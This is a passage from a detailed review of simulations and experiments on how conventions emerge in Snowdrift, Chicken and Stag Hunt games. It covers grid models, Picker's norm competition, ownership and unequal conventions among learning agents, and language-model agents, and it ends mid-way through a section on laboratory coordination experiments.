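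On the grid, slightly more agents shovelled than in a well-mixed population when r was low, but fewer did when r was medium or high. When r was high enough, no agents shovelled, although some would have in a well-mixed population. According to Hauert's website, EvoLudo, the result holds on square, triangular and hexagonal grids, whether agents update together or one at a time.

The reason is how much cooperators and defectors each gain from a cluster. The table uses the payoffs from the first section to show how much more each earns when a cooperator replaces one defecting neighbour.

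| Game | Gain to a cooperator | Gain to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 |
| Chicken | 2 | 5 |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 4 |

In Stag Hunt, stag hunters benefit from clustering together, while the hare hunters next to them do not. In Snowdrift, shovellers in a cluster gain little from each other, but an agent at the edge who stays in the car gains a lot. Neighbouring shovellers then copy that agent, and the cluster breaks up.

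Shovellers also depend less on clusters than cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma do. A lone shoveller with four neighbours who stay in the car gets 8, and each neighbour gets 4 from it. A lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets −4, and each neighbour gets 4 from it. Such cooperators therefore survive only in compact groups. EvoLudo shows shovellers in small, isolated groups and thin branches, where agents who stay in the car fill the gaps.

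### How much depends on the copying rule

Eight years earlier, Killingback and Doebeli had simulated Hawk-Dove on a grid and found fewer Hawks, and so more cooperation, than in a well-mixed population. This seems to contradict the later result, since Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift have the same payoff ordering.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, traced the contradiction to the copying rule. Killingback and Doebeli had used copy-the-best, as Nowak and May had, while Hauert and Doebeli had used the replicator rule. Roca and colleagues simulated 1,681 payoff combinations, including all the games discussed here, 100 times each with 10,000 agents. They repeated this for several copying rules and for grids on which each agent had four, six or eight neighbours. They also compared each grid with a random network in which agents had the same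 number of neighbours, to separate the effect of living on a grid from that of having few partners.

With the replicator rule, grids raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt, lowered it somewhat in Snowdrift and made almost no difference to the Prisoner's Dilemma. With copy-the-best, grids with six or eight neighbours raised cooperation in all three. The results differ because copy-the-best involves no chance, so a straight border between cooperators and defectors stays straight as it moves forward and leaves no notches for defectors to exploit.

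Grids made much more difference when an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, as many are on a grid where each agent has eight neighbours and none are where each has four. An agent that starts hunting stag beside a cluster of stag hunters then has several of them as neighbours, not just the one it copied.

Roca and colleagues also doubted that Snowdrift's payoffs alone could explain Hauert and Doebeli's result. If they did, clusters would have to stop helping cooperation abruptly at the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, because Nowak and May's payoffs were almost exactly on it. But neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly there. In a later review, *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), they concluded that under a given copying rule, a grid affects both games similarly, helping cooperation when T is low and hurting it when T is high. The payoff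 comparison above still explains why clusters are weaker in Snowdrift, but the outcome also depends on the copying rule.

The benefit in the Stag Hunt was the most reliable finding, but all these rules involve copying. When the villagers around the lake chose best responses instead, two mistaken hare hunters could destroy the stag convention. Sysi-Aho and colleagues also used best responses, in Snowdrift on a grid, and found the reverse of Hauert and Doebeli's pattern, with more shovelling where Hauert and Doebeli had found less.

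### When some agents have many more neighbours

On a grid everyone has the same number of neighbours, but in real social networks a few people have far more contacts than most. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, simulated such networks with 10,000 agents and found more cooperation in Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In networks where newcomers linked mostly to agents who already had many links, agents who stayed in the car died out at every Snowdrift payoff tested.

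Well-connected agents influence others because they play more games and so earn more in total. With the Snowdrift payoffs used here, a shoveller with 20 neighbours, half of whom shovel, gets 50, while an agent who stays in the car and has four shovelling neighbours gets 16. Others therefore copy the well-connected shoveller, whose total rises towards 60 as its neighbours start to shovel. A well-connected agent who stays in the car gets 40 from the same 20 neighbours, but its total falls towards 0 as the neighbours copy it.

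Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, found instead that networks raised cooperation in all three games, but least when some agents had many more neighbours than others. This is probably because their agents compared payoffs from a single game with one neighbour, so having more neighbours gave an agent no advantage. Whether well-connected agents help cooperation in these models depends on whether others compare total payoffs or payoffs per game.

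The two studies agree that Hauert and Doebeli's result does not extend to every network. Iyer and Killingback suggest that it may apply only to grids. They also tested four real networks, including one of 12,968 Facebook users in New Orleans. Shovelling was more common on all four than in a well-mixed population, though only slightly on the Facebook network. Their version of the Stag Hunt had a tipping point of 0.6 and started with half the agents cooperating, so cooperation would fail in a well-mixed population. It prevailed on networks where agents had fewer than about 11 neighbours on average.

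Roca and colleagues found that links between an agent's neighbours were crucial on grids, but Iyer and Killingback found that such links had almost no effect. The studies differ in their networks and in how agents compare payoffs, so they do not show which difference explains the conflicting results.

Someone who sees only the overall share of cooperators in a network could mistake which game people are playing. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) had every pair of neighbours play the Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents had similar numbers of neighbours, cooperators and defectors coexisted, as in Snowdrift. When the numbers were very uneven, the population behaved as if it were playing a coordination game.

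Recent work has added cases but has not produced a general rule. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) treats Hauert and Doebeli's result as established for the ordinary grid, but leaves open what happens when groups also compete. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) derives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio for Snowdrift that depends on the population's structure. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), players' choices change their environment. A square grid kept cooperation from dying out in this model, but a strong temptation to defect still reduced cooperation in Snowdrift.

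Other researchers have replaced copying with language models that choose each move. In *NetworkGames* (2025), groups of 50 such agents with assigned personalities played 20 rounds of Snowdrift or the Stag Hunt. They cooperated most on regular networks and less as the links became more random. Because this result compares kinds of network, it does not test whether a grid does worse than a well-mixed population.

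There is therefore good evidence that a grid lowers cooperation in Snowdrift when agents follow the replicator rule and shovelling is fairly costly. This result does not hold for neighbourhoods in general, let alone for social networks.

### Picker's competing norms

The legal scholar Randal Picker brought this method to law. Cass Sunstein and Lawrence Lessig had argued that people can get stuck with a bad norm because no individual can change it, and that this gives government a reason to step in. In *Simple Games in a Complex World*, Picker (1997) used simulations to find out how often people would settle on the better of two norms without help.

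Picker set aside the Prisoner's Dilemma because people who work out its payoffs will defect. Of 100 simulations in which a quarter of the agents had worked out the payoffs, 85 ended with everyone defecting. Picker's main model was a coordination game in which two neighbours each get 1 if both follow the old norm, b if both follow the new one, and 0 if they differ. Since b is always above 1, everyone prefers the new norm.

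Picker's model placed 10,201 agents on a 101 × 101 grid, and in the basic version each agent played its eight neighbours. Agents did not need to know the game's payoff table. Each compared its own total payoff with its neighbours' totals and adopted the norm that had produced the highest. Picker ran the model 100 times for every starting share of the old norm from 1% to 99%.

With b = 1.65, the new norm took over in every run when at most 85% of agents started with the old one. At about 89%, each norm won equally often, and by 96% the old norm always won. When agents chose their first norm at random with equal odds, the new norm won every time, even with b as low as 1.15.

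Picker also varied how many neighbours each agent played with and how many it could see. The table gives roughly the highest starting share of the old norm at which the new norm still won all 100 runs.

| Neighbours played and seen | b = 1.65 | b = 1.35 | b = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play eight, see the same eight | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Play four, see the same four | 78% | 67% | 8% |
| Play four, see eight | 89% | 88% | 64% |

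More information usually helped the new norm win. When b was 1.10 and agents played with eight neighbours and saw only those eight, the new norm was certain to win only if no more than 16% of agents started with the old one. This limit rose to 70% if agents could see two squares in every direction, and to 54% if they instead compared each norm's average payoff. At b = 1.65, however, agents who saw further settled sooner but ended up with the old norm slightly more often.

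### Seeding a better norm

These results depend on whether a small cluster can grow. Suppose nine agents in a three-by-three block follow the new norm and everyone else follows the old one. The agent in the middle gets 8b, the highest possible total, so the other eight keep the new norm too. Outsiders next to the block's sides can see a member with five like-minded neighbours, who gets 5b, and a follower of the old norm who gets 8. They switch if b is above 1.6, because 5b is then greater than 8.

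With b = 1.65, even a two-by-three block can grow, because its best-placed members get 5b = 8.25. A two-by-two block dies out, because its members get only 3b = 4.95 and can see neighbours with the old norm who get 7. Six adopters in a two-by-three block can therefore convert all 10,201 agents, while a larger number scattered across the grid may all abandon the new norm.

If b is below 1.6, the three-by-three block stays unchanged, and both norms can persist side by side. With b = 1.25, an agent at the corner of the block gets 3.75 from the new norm but would get 5 from the old one. It never switches because it keeps copying the agent in the middle, who does much better because all its neighbours follow the new norm. Picker recognised that such outcomes are not Nash equilibria and that it is implausible for people to repeat this mistake forever.

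Picker concluded that large-scale legal intervention is unjustified where people have a shared interest in the norm, because individual choices usually lead to the better one. The case for action is stronger when a new norm has to displace an established one, since nearly everyone starts with the old one. Even then, Picker recommended creating a few local clusters of people who follow the new norm, and considered this low-risk because a cluster with a worse norm would die out. Charities or firms could create clusters as well as governments, as when families in China pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Governments could also spread information about how others are faring.

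That last claim holds only if the difference between the norms is large enough. In Picker's own model, a three-by-three block of agents following the worse norm survives among agents following the better one whenever b is below 8/7 (about 1.14). The block does not spread, but the agents in it remain worse off than everyone else.

A larger limitation is that the game favours the better norm. An agent who knew the payoffs would prefer the new norm whenever more than 1/(1 + b) of its neighbours followed it, which is 38% when b = 1.65. The new norm is therefore risk dominant as well as better for everyone, whereas in the Stag Hunt the better convention is the riskier one.

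With the Stag Hunt payoffs used here and eight neighbours, a hare hunter always gets 24. A stag hunter gets 32 inside a cluster but only 20 on a straight edge. If agents see one square in each direction, hare hunters at the edge see no stag hunter earning more than they do, so stag hunting never spreads. If they see two squares, they see stag hunters earning 32 and switch, and a block of nine stag hunters eventually converts the whole grid. Those who switch at a straight edge drop from 24 to 20 for one round, until the border moves past them. Information therefore matters more in the Stag Hunt than in Picker's game, but seeing further helps only because agents copy others without checking whether their own position is the same.

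Picker listed as further limitations that the agents never disagree about which norm is better, that only two norms compete, and that nobody experiments, changes location or loses anything by switching. The first limitation rules out Chicken, where any rule about who yields favours one side in each meeting. The model does not cover property or right of way, so its conclusion about legal intervention should not be extended to them.

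### Chandler's simplification

Chandler (2003), in *Simpler Games*, proved that Picker's model is equivalent to a cellular automaton, a grid on which each square changes according to a fixed rule about the squares around it. An agent's next choice depends on its neighbours' payoffs, which depend on their neighbours' choices, so in the basic version the present choices in a five-by-five block determine what the agent in the middle will do next. One could list the middle agent's next choice for every possible block and then run the model without calculating any payoffs.

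Chandler could then use the physicist Stephen Wolfram's classification of cellular automata, which divides their behaviour into four types: uniform, regular, chaotic and complex. Which type appears depends on who is connected to whom and how people learn.

The equivalence also shows that small changes in b can make no difference. Agents only compare a whole-number multiple of b, up to 8b, with a whole number up to eight. These comparisons come out the same way for every b between 1 and 8/7, so b = 1.05, 1.10 and 1.14 all give exactly the same automaton. Picker found that the new norm was certain to win at starting shares of up to 17%, 16% and 17% respectively, and these differences must be due to chance. At b = 1.15, just past 8/7, the figure jumps to 60%.

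### What the grids add to the equations

The replicator equation tracks only how many people follow each convention. A simulation also tracks where those people are, which can decide the outcome, as with Picker's six adopters. Simulations can also show how often random starting points lead to each convention, whereas equilibrium theory only identifies the possible conventions.

Simulations can also explain why neighbouring places keep different norms. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2006), in *The Emergence of Local Norms in Networks*, modelled doctors who choose between drugs and surgery. Drugs suit older patients better, surgery suits younger ones, and each treatment becomes more attractive if neighbouring doctors use it. Where most patients are old, doctors come to prescribe drugs to nearly everyone, including the young, while surgery becomes the norm in a younger region next door. These differences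 can last a long time even though doctors on the border deal with both regions and sometimes make mistakes. They have a firmer basis than the mixed outcomes in Picker's model because they do not require anyone to keep copying a neighbour in a different position.

The main weakness of these models is that small technical choices, such as whether agents move at the same time, can change the result. Suppose that in Snowdrift, shovellers and agents who stay in the car alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and each has four neighbours. The shovellers get 8 and the others get 16. If everyone copies the best-earning neighbour at once, all the shovellers stop together, and no shovellers are left to copy when the payoffs fall to 0. If agents update one at a time, each shoveller who stops lowers its neighbours' payoffs, so the rest soon have less reason to follow and shovelling never dies out.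 If agents instead chose the best response to their neighbours' current actions, nobody would change, since each agent is already doing the opposite of its neighbours.

People rarely all reconsider at the same moment, so results that depend on their doing so deserve little weight. Huberman and Glance raised this objection to Nowak and May's work in 1993, after finding that cooperation vanished in one of Nowak and May's games when agents updated one at a time. Roca and colleagues later found that timing seldom mattered much, and that under copy-the-best it made an important difference only in a small set of Snowdrift games. In Picker's model with b = 1.35, updating separately raised the old norm's maximum starting share at which the new norm was certain to win from 65% to 75%, and eliminated the mixed outcomes.

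Stopping a simulation too early can also mislead. Roca and colleagues criticised an earlier survey by Hauert, which concluded that the copying rule hardly mattered, for stopping after 48 rounds. Populations of that size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle.

No one has measured the payoffs that these models take as given. Whether Picker's new norm can take over when half the agents start with it depends on whether it is 14% or 15% better than the old one, and no survey of a real community could measure a norm's value that precisely. The threshold also depends on the grid. It is 8/7 when agents have eight neighbours and 4/3 when they have four, and real people's social circles are less uniform. The simulations are more informative about the direction of an effect, such as the benefit of seeing further, than about where a threshold lies.

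Agents in these grid models of Snowdrift and Chicken can shovel or stay in the car, but they also cannot make that choice depend on who arrived first. The models therefore predict how many people give way, but not whether a rule such as owner-keeps will emerge to decide who does.

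## Simulations of learning agents: ownership and unequal conventions

In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated games of Chicken in which agents choose their partners. Every agent visits one other agent in each round, and can learn to behave differently as host and as visitor. If the host counts as the owner and the visitor as the newcomer, either owner-keeps or newcomer-takes could develop, but newcomer-takes was far more common.

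The agents learn by reinforcement, which means that they tend to repeat whatever has earned them something. Each agent has a weight for every option and chooses an option with a probability proportional to its weight. It has separate weights for what to do as host, what to do as visitor and whom to visit. After a game, the weight w of each option the agent could have chosen becomes

w′ = (1 − δ)w + π,

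where π is the payoff if the agent chose that option and 0 if it did not. In most runs δ was 0.01, so old experience slowly faded, and agents chose at random 1% of the time. They did not know the payoff table, see what others earned or form beliefs about them.

This rule needs payoffs that are never negative, so Foley and colleagues set T = 1 and P = 0. On that scale the Chicken payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, one of the combinations they simulated. Suppose there are 20 agents and all weights start at 1. An agent visits a host and holds out, the host yields, and the visitor gets 1. Its chance of holding out on its next visit rises from 50% to about 67%, and its chance of returning to the same host rises from 5% to 10%. If the host had held out too, the visitor would have got 0, and neither choice would have become more likely.

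### Why choosing partners favours the newcomer

A visitor does better with a host who yields, whatever the visitor does. With the original payoffs, a visitor who holds out gets 4 from such a host instead of −1, and a visitor who yields gets 2 instead of 0. Visitors therefore return to hosts who yield.

Suppose a third of hosts yield. If visitors chose hosts at random, holding out and yielding would earn them the same. But if they have learned to visit each yielding host twice as often as each host who resists, half of all visits are to yielding hosts. Holding out then earns a visitor 1.5 on average and yielding earns 1, so visitors learn to hold out. Hosts who face such visitors get 0 by yielding and −1 by resisting, so they learn to yield. Hosts would also prefer visitors who yield, but they cannot choose who comes, so no similar process leads visitors to yield.

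In most runs, a few popular hosts appeared first. A host that happened to yield slightly more often attracted visitors who held out, and it learned from these visits to yield even more. The population could stay in this pattern unless agents sometimes chose at random, which let the popular hosts find one another and learn to hold out when visiting. The rest of the population then followed.

When Foley and colleagues made agents visit each other at random, owner-keeps and newcomer-takes emerged equally often. When agents chose whom to visit, newcomer-takes dominated across nearly the whole range of symmetric Chicken payoffs, with 20 agents as well as with 2,000. Owner-keeps emerged more often only when the payoffs strongly favoured it, for instance when hosts had much more to gain from holding out than visitors did.

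### How much of Hume's account survives

Foley and colleagues conclude that ownership is probably widespread because holding a resource is valuable in itself, not because ownership is a convenient way to avoid fights. This challenges Hume's and Sugden's view of property as a convention.

The challenge is weaker than it looks, because a host in this model is not much like an owner. A host who yields is still at home when the next visitor arrives. The rule is more like offering a guest the best chair than giving the guest the house. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a host who gives way either keeps the territory or easily finds another. Hume's argument starts from scarcity, which they acknowledge could change the result.

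The model also gives no reward for deterrence. Agents earn payoffs only when they meet, so a host whom everyone avoids earns nothing at home, whereas a real farmer whom thieves avoid keeps the whole harvest. If being left alone were worth even 1 per round, a host with a reputation for resisting could do better than one who yields to every visitor and gets 0.

The simulations undermine the idea that we should expect owner-keeps simply because it prevents fights. Newcomer-takes prevents them equally well, and a plausible way of learning can favour it. The simulations also strengthen Hume's claim that a convention can begin without a promise, since these agents reach one without even having expectations.

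### Labels that start out meaning nothing

Host and visitor are temporary roles, so everyone gets a turn at the better payoff, but inequality lasts when the cue is a fixed trait. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulated 100 agents with the same abilities and rules, half of them labelled dark and half light. Pairs met at random to divide a pie, and each agent demanded 30%, 50% or 70% of it. Both got what they demanded if the total was no more than 100%, and nothing otherwise.

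Without the middle demand, this would almost be a game of Chicken, because the best response to a demand of 30 is to demand 70, and vice versa. The middle demand adds an equilibrium in which both ask for half.

Each agent remembered its last 20 opponents and their labels. It chose a demand at random 20% of the time and otherwise made the demand that would have earned the most against the remembered opponents with the same label as its current one. Suppose a light agent remembers 20 dark opponents, of whom 15 demanded 70 and five demanded 50. Demanding 30 would have earned an average of 30, demanding 50 would have earned 12.5 and demanding 70 would have earned nothing. The light agent therefore demands 30, and dark agents who meet it learn to demand 70.

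In one run, agents learned within 225 periods to share equally within their own group, while in dealings between the groups dark agents took 70 and left light agents 30. In another, dark agents also shared equally among themselves, but light agents kept conflicting with one another over how to divide the pie. Other starting points led to equal sharing between the groups. Since the labels made no difference to ability, only early accidents decided whether a group gained.

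Equal sharing is nevertheless the stochastically stable outcome, because unequal division takes fewer mistakes to undo. A dark agent used to getting 70 will switch to demanding 50 once six of the 20 light opponents it remembers have demanded 50. An agent used to equal shares will give in and demand 30 only if more than eight of the 20 opponents it remembers have demanded 70.

Reaching equal sharing can still take a very long time. Even without labels, ten agents who remembered 13 opponents took more than 100,000 periods on average to get there from constant quarrelling. Axtell and colleagues did not estimate how long the class system lasts, because that system collapsed too rarely to measure even in small populations.

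### Group size and deliberate defiance

Groups of different sizes can end up unequal because they learn at different speeds. Suppose 10 people from one group and 90 from another meet at random and play Chicken, and everyone learns separately how to treat the other group. About 91% of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, but only 10% of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. Minority members therefore learn about the majority nine times as fast as majority members learn about the minority.

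Learning faster than the majority can help or harm a minority. If both groups start by yielding half the time, holding out earns more. The minority learns to hold out first, and the majority then does best to yield. If both start by yielding a quarter of the time, yielding earns more, so the minority learns to yield first and the majority learns to hold out.

Size also matters once a convention exists. In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) ask why unequal conventions persist even when an equal one would produce more in total. In their game, members of two groups, rich and poor, get nothing unless they agree on the same terms. Suppose the unequal terms give a rich person 4 and a poor person 1, while the equal terms give each of them 3. For groups of 28 people each, the table shows how many members of one group must deviate at once before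 the other group has a reason to change.

| Convention | Poor people needed to end it | Rich people needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal terms | 16 | 7 |
| Equal terms | 12 | 21 |

If all mistakes are equally likely, the unequal convention ends most easily when seven rich people offer equal terms by accident, and the equal convention when 12 poor people accept worse terms by accident. The equal convention lasts longer, but both changes are started by people who will lose from them. Hwang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since the people who defy a convention are usually those who would gain from replacing it.

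Suppose people deviate only in their own group's interest. Ending the unequal convention takes 16 poor people, and ending the equal one takes 21 rich people, so the equal convention still lasts longer. But if there are twice as many poor people, 32 of the 56 poor people must defy the unequal convention together to end it. It is then harder to end than the equal convention, although it produces a total of 5 per meeting and the equal one produces 6.

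The result also holds if people sometimes deviate against their group's interest, as long as this is rare enough. Like Bergin and Lipman, Hwang and colleagues let the probabilities differ by an exponent. Deviations that serve the group have probability ε, and those that harm it have probability ε^ι. In this example, the result requires ι to be above 3. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which subjects departed from their best response 20.85% of the time when it was the option they liked less, and 2.25% of the time when it was the one they preferred. Taken at face value, these rates imply that ι is about 2.4. People do seem to deviate on purpose, but their harmful deviations are not quite rare enough for the unequal convention to last longest in this example.

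A larger group's disadvantage also depends on people deciding separately whether to defy the convention. If they organise a strike or boycott, a large group may be stronger than a small one. Hwang and colleagues accept that acts of defiance are probably correlated in reality, but they leave organised action out of the model.

### Does power decide which rule wins?

The political scientist Jack Knight gives chance a much smaller role. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, explains Knight's argument through "breakdown values", the payoffs people get if they fail to agree. If disagreement would hurt one side much more than the other, both sides know it, and the more vulnerable side gives way. After many such meetings, people come to expect that kind of person to give way. Knight thinks accounts of spontaneous order, such as Friedrich Hayek's, work best in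 the special case where people care little about which rule wins.

One of Farrell's examples has the structure of Chicken. In the American South before the civil rights movement, people expected Black pedestrians to make way for White pedestrians on the pavement. A Black pedestrian who refused risked far more than a White one.

The bridge game shows how much such a difference can matter. Suppose a crash costs one driver 1, as before, and the other 6. The first driver should hold out if the chance that the other will yield is above 1/3, but the vulnerable driver should do so only if it is above 3/4. If each driver's initial guess is equally likely to be any probability from 0 to 1, there is a 1/2 chance that the vulnerable driver yields and the other goes. The chance of the reverse is only 1/12. (Otherwise they crash or both yield.)

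So power makes one outcome six times as likely as the other at the first meeting, but both rules are still equilibria. The rule that favours the stronger side is harder to upset, as it is when owners value the prize more than newcomers do. It would collapse only once two thirds of the vulnerable drivers held out by mistake, while the opposite rule would collapse if just over a quarter of the less vulnerable drivers did.

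Starting points also mattered in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010), which simulated two groups with different preferences playing the Stag Hunt within and between groups. The paper's example is a beach where some people prefer to wear swimsuits and others prefer to be naked, but everyone cares more about fitting in. Usually both groups adopted the behaviour that one of them preferred. They kept separate norms only if they had similar power and started with similar shares of people following their own preference. Power included group size as well as wealth and status, so the model does not isolate the threat of a worse breakdown that Knight has in mind.

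*Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) tests Knight's argument more closely by letting the stronger player win fights. It ranked 20 agents and gave the higher-ranked one a bonus whenever both held out. When agents met at random and the bonus was small, they all followed either owner-keeps or newcomer-takes. Once the bonus was at least as large as the payoff for yielding to someone who holds out, the top-ranked agents began to hold out in every encounter. With a still larger bonus, the convention disappeared, and the top half of the ranking always held out while the bottom half always yielded.

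When agents could instead choose whom to visit, they stopped visiting the bullies. Bullies never made up more than about a fifth of the population, and most of the other agents followed newcomer-takes. If rank depended on past earnings, bullies without visitors eventually lost their power too. This is consistent with Knight's argument, because a person who can go elsewhere gets more when an agreement breaks down. Power should therefore shape conventions most where the weaker side cannot leave.

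### Conventions among language models

The agents described so far follow simple arithmetic rules. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used language models instead. In each interaction, two of 24 agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but no indication that it belonged to a larger group. Groups using each of the four models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, reached a common letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached a common letter.

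Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when agents with no memory showed no preference between them. With the letters Q and M, for example, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 51% of the time in their first interaction, which is consistent with an even split, but about 56% of the time by their third. The agents had reacted differently to equivalent histories. Those that had played M and then Q, failing both times, went back to M in 85% of cases, but those that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, went back to Q in only 45%. Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents who always used a rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established.

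Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models Barrie and Törnberg questioned had responded as if they had a single partner. If agents had rigidly repeated their first success, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. Textbook knowledge also would not explain why Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned an established letter without any committed minority.

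The reply convincingly explains how one letter came to win. But the models are still not a substitute for people who have no conventions yet, because their training text is full of human conventions. The study also used a pure coordination game, so it has no bearing on who yields in Chicken or whether anyone will risk hunting stag. The language models in *NetworkGames* did play Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, but the results described earlier concern how often they cooperated, not whether they adopted a rule for who gives way.

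### From simulated agents to people

A simulation can prove that certain conditions are enough to produce a convention. Axtell and colleagues' model shows that lasting inequality between groups does not require prejudice, differences in ability or an unequal law. This does not establish that any actual inequality began by accident, because Knight describes a different cause that would produce the same pattern.

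As on the grids, the learning rule can change the result. Visitors who learn from their own payoffs tend towards newcomer-takes, whereas in *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, agents copy whoever has just beaten them, and all of them end up holding out. We need evidence about people to tell which rule is closer to how they learn. The time scale also needs checking, because Foley and colleagues ran their simulations for a million rounds, far more than the number of disputes anyone has in a lifetime.

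Some simulations assume part of what they might seem to explain. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, simulated cars at a junction, with payoffs close to those of Chicken. A central program detected conflicts, wrote possible rules such as "give way to the right" and gave them to the cars. The rules that worked best then spread. The method is useful for designing traffic rules, but it doesn't explain how drivers would think of a rule in the first place.

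Two explanations for the same kind of convention may still predict different beneficiaries. If labels get their meaning by chance, the favoured group should vary from one society to another, and about half of all unequal conventions between men and women should favour women. If conventions result from differences in power, they should mostly favour the side with less to lose from a breakdown. According to Farrell, Knight points out that informal rules have put women at a disadvantage across a wide variety of societies. This supports the power explanation, but less strongly than the number of societies suggests, because many inherited their rules from common ancestors or copied them from neighbours.

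## Laboratory experiments on Stag Hunt and on replacing a convention

One of the first experiments of this kind used a harsher relative of the Stag Hunt, in which a single person who holds back spoils the hunt for everyone. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University to choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round, a student earned

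60 cents + 20 cents × the group's lowest effort − 10 cents × the student's own effort.

If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a student who goes higher than the others pays 10 cents a step and gains nothing, while one who goes lower saves 10 cents a step but loses 20. After each round, the students learned only the lowest effort anyone had chosen.

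Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives these results:

| Who played together | Cost of each step of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 10 cents | 72% at the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Whole group, afterwards | Nothing | 96% at the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Whole group, with the cost restored | 10 cents | 84% at the lowest effort within five rounds |
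| Pairs that stayed together | 10 cents | 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | 10 cents | No clear trend |

The students evidently understood the payoffs, since nearly all of them chose 7 when effort was free. The large groups failed to settle on 7 because their members doubted one another. Someone deciding between 7 and 1 does better with 7 only if the chance that nobody else chooses 1 is above 1/2. A single partner must therefore be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 14 others choosing independently must be more than 95% likely to do so.

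When students changed partners every round, the tipping point between an effort of 7 and an effort of 1 was exactly 1/2, so neither was risk dominant, and choices drifted. Students who kept the same partner could also choose a high effort in the hope that the partner would follow.

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one player's low effort could do little to reduce the others' payoffs. Groups of nine almost always settled on their first-round median within ten rounds. Members of a group whose first median was 4 would earn $1.00 each per round from then on, although they could have earned $1.30 if everyone had chosen 7.

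A group that keeps choosing low efforts after a low first round may be following a convention set by that round, or its members may be cautious people who would have chosen low efforts anyway. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli separated the two explanations by assigning precedents at random in a many-player Stag Hunt. Precedent affected later play, but less than comparing groups with naturally different histories would suggest.

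### Stag Hunts between two people

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played two-person games with changing partners and no communication. In eight of the sessions, 110 people played a game equivalent to the Stag Hunt used here. Of these, 60% hunted stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth.

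Sessions varied widely around this average. By the eighth round, at least one session had everyone hunting stag and at least one other had everyone hunting hare, so groups with identical payoffs ended up with different conventions, as in the two valleys with identical bridges. Chance could produce some of this variation. If each of ten people hunts stag with probability 0.6, about one group in six will start with eight or more stag hunters, which is enough to pass the tipping point of 3/4.

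Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) tested whether the cost of a wrong choice matters. They had 192 people play 75 rounds in groups of eight, with each group playing one of three games. The tipping point was 4/5 in all three. On a scale where a shared stag is worth 45 and hunting it alone is worth 0, the games were:

| Hare, if the other hunts stag | Hare, if the other hunts hare | Loss from choosing stag if half the others hunt it | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
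|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 15 | 53% | 31% |
| 40 | 20 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 42 | 12 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% |

The percentages come from Dal Bó and colleagues, and those in the last row include 64 people from a later experiment with the same game. Stag hunting fell furthest where a player lost the most by hunting stag when the other hunted hare. This fits Young's assumption that people make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it.

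However, the games also differ in how safe the hare is. It pays between 35 and 40 in the first game and between 12 and 42 in the last. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* varied the cost of a wrong choice and the relative safety of the hare separately. Raising the cost did not change how often people hunted stag, but making the hare's payoff steadier relative to the stag's sharply increased hare hunting. So the original result may be due more to the appeal of a safe option than to the cost of mistakes.

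### How well risk dominance predicts play

Most of the eight earlier experiments used games in which hare was risk dominant, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new one with a wider range. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students at Brown University played 16 games at once with a partner they had not met before. A shared stag was always worth 90 points and a shared hare 60. The other two payoffs varied, and in half the games a hare hunter did worse if the partner hunted stag. Those games depart from the usual Stag Hunt ordering but have the same two pure equilibria. Seven of the 16 games show the pattern:

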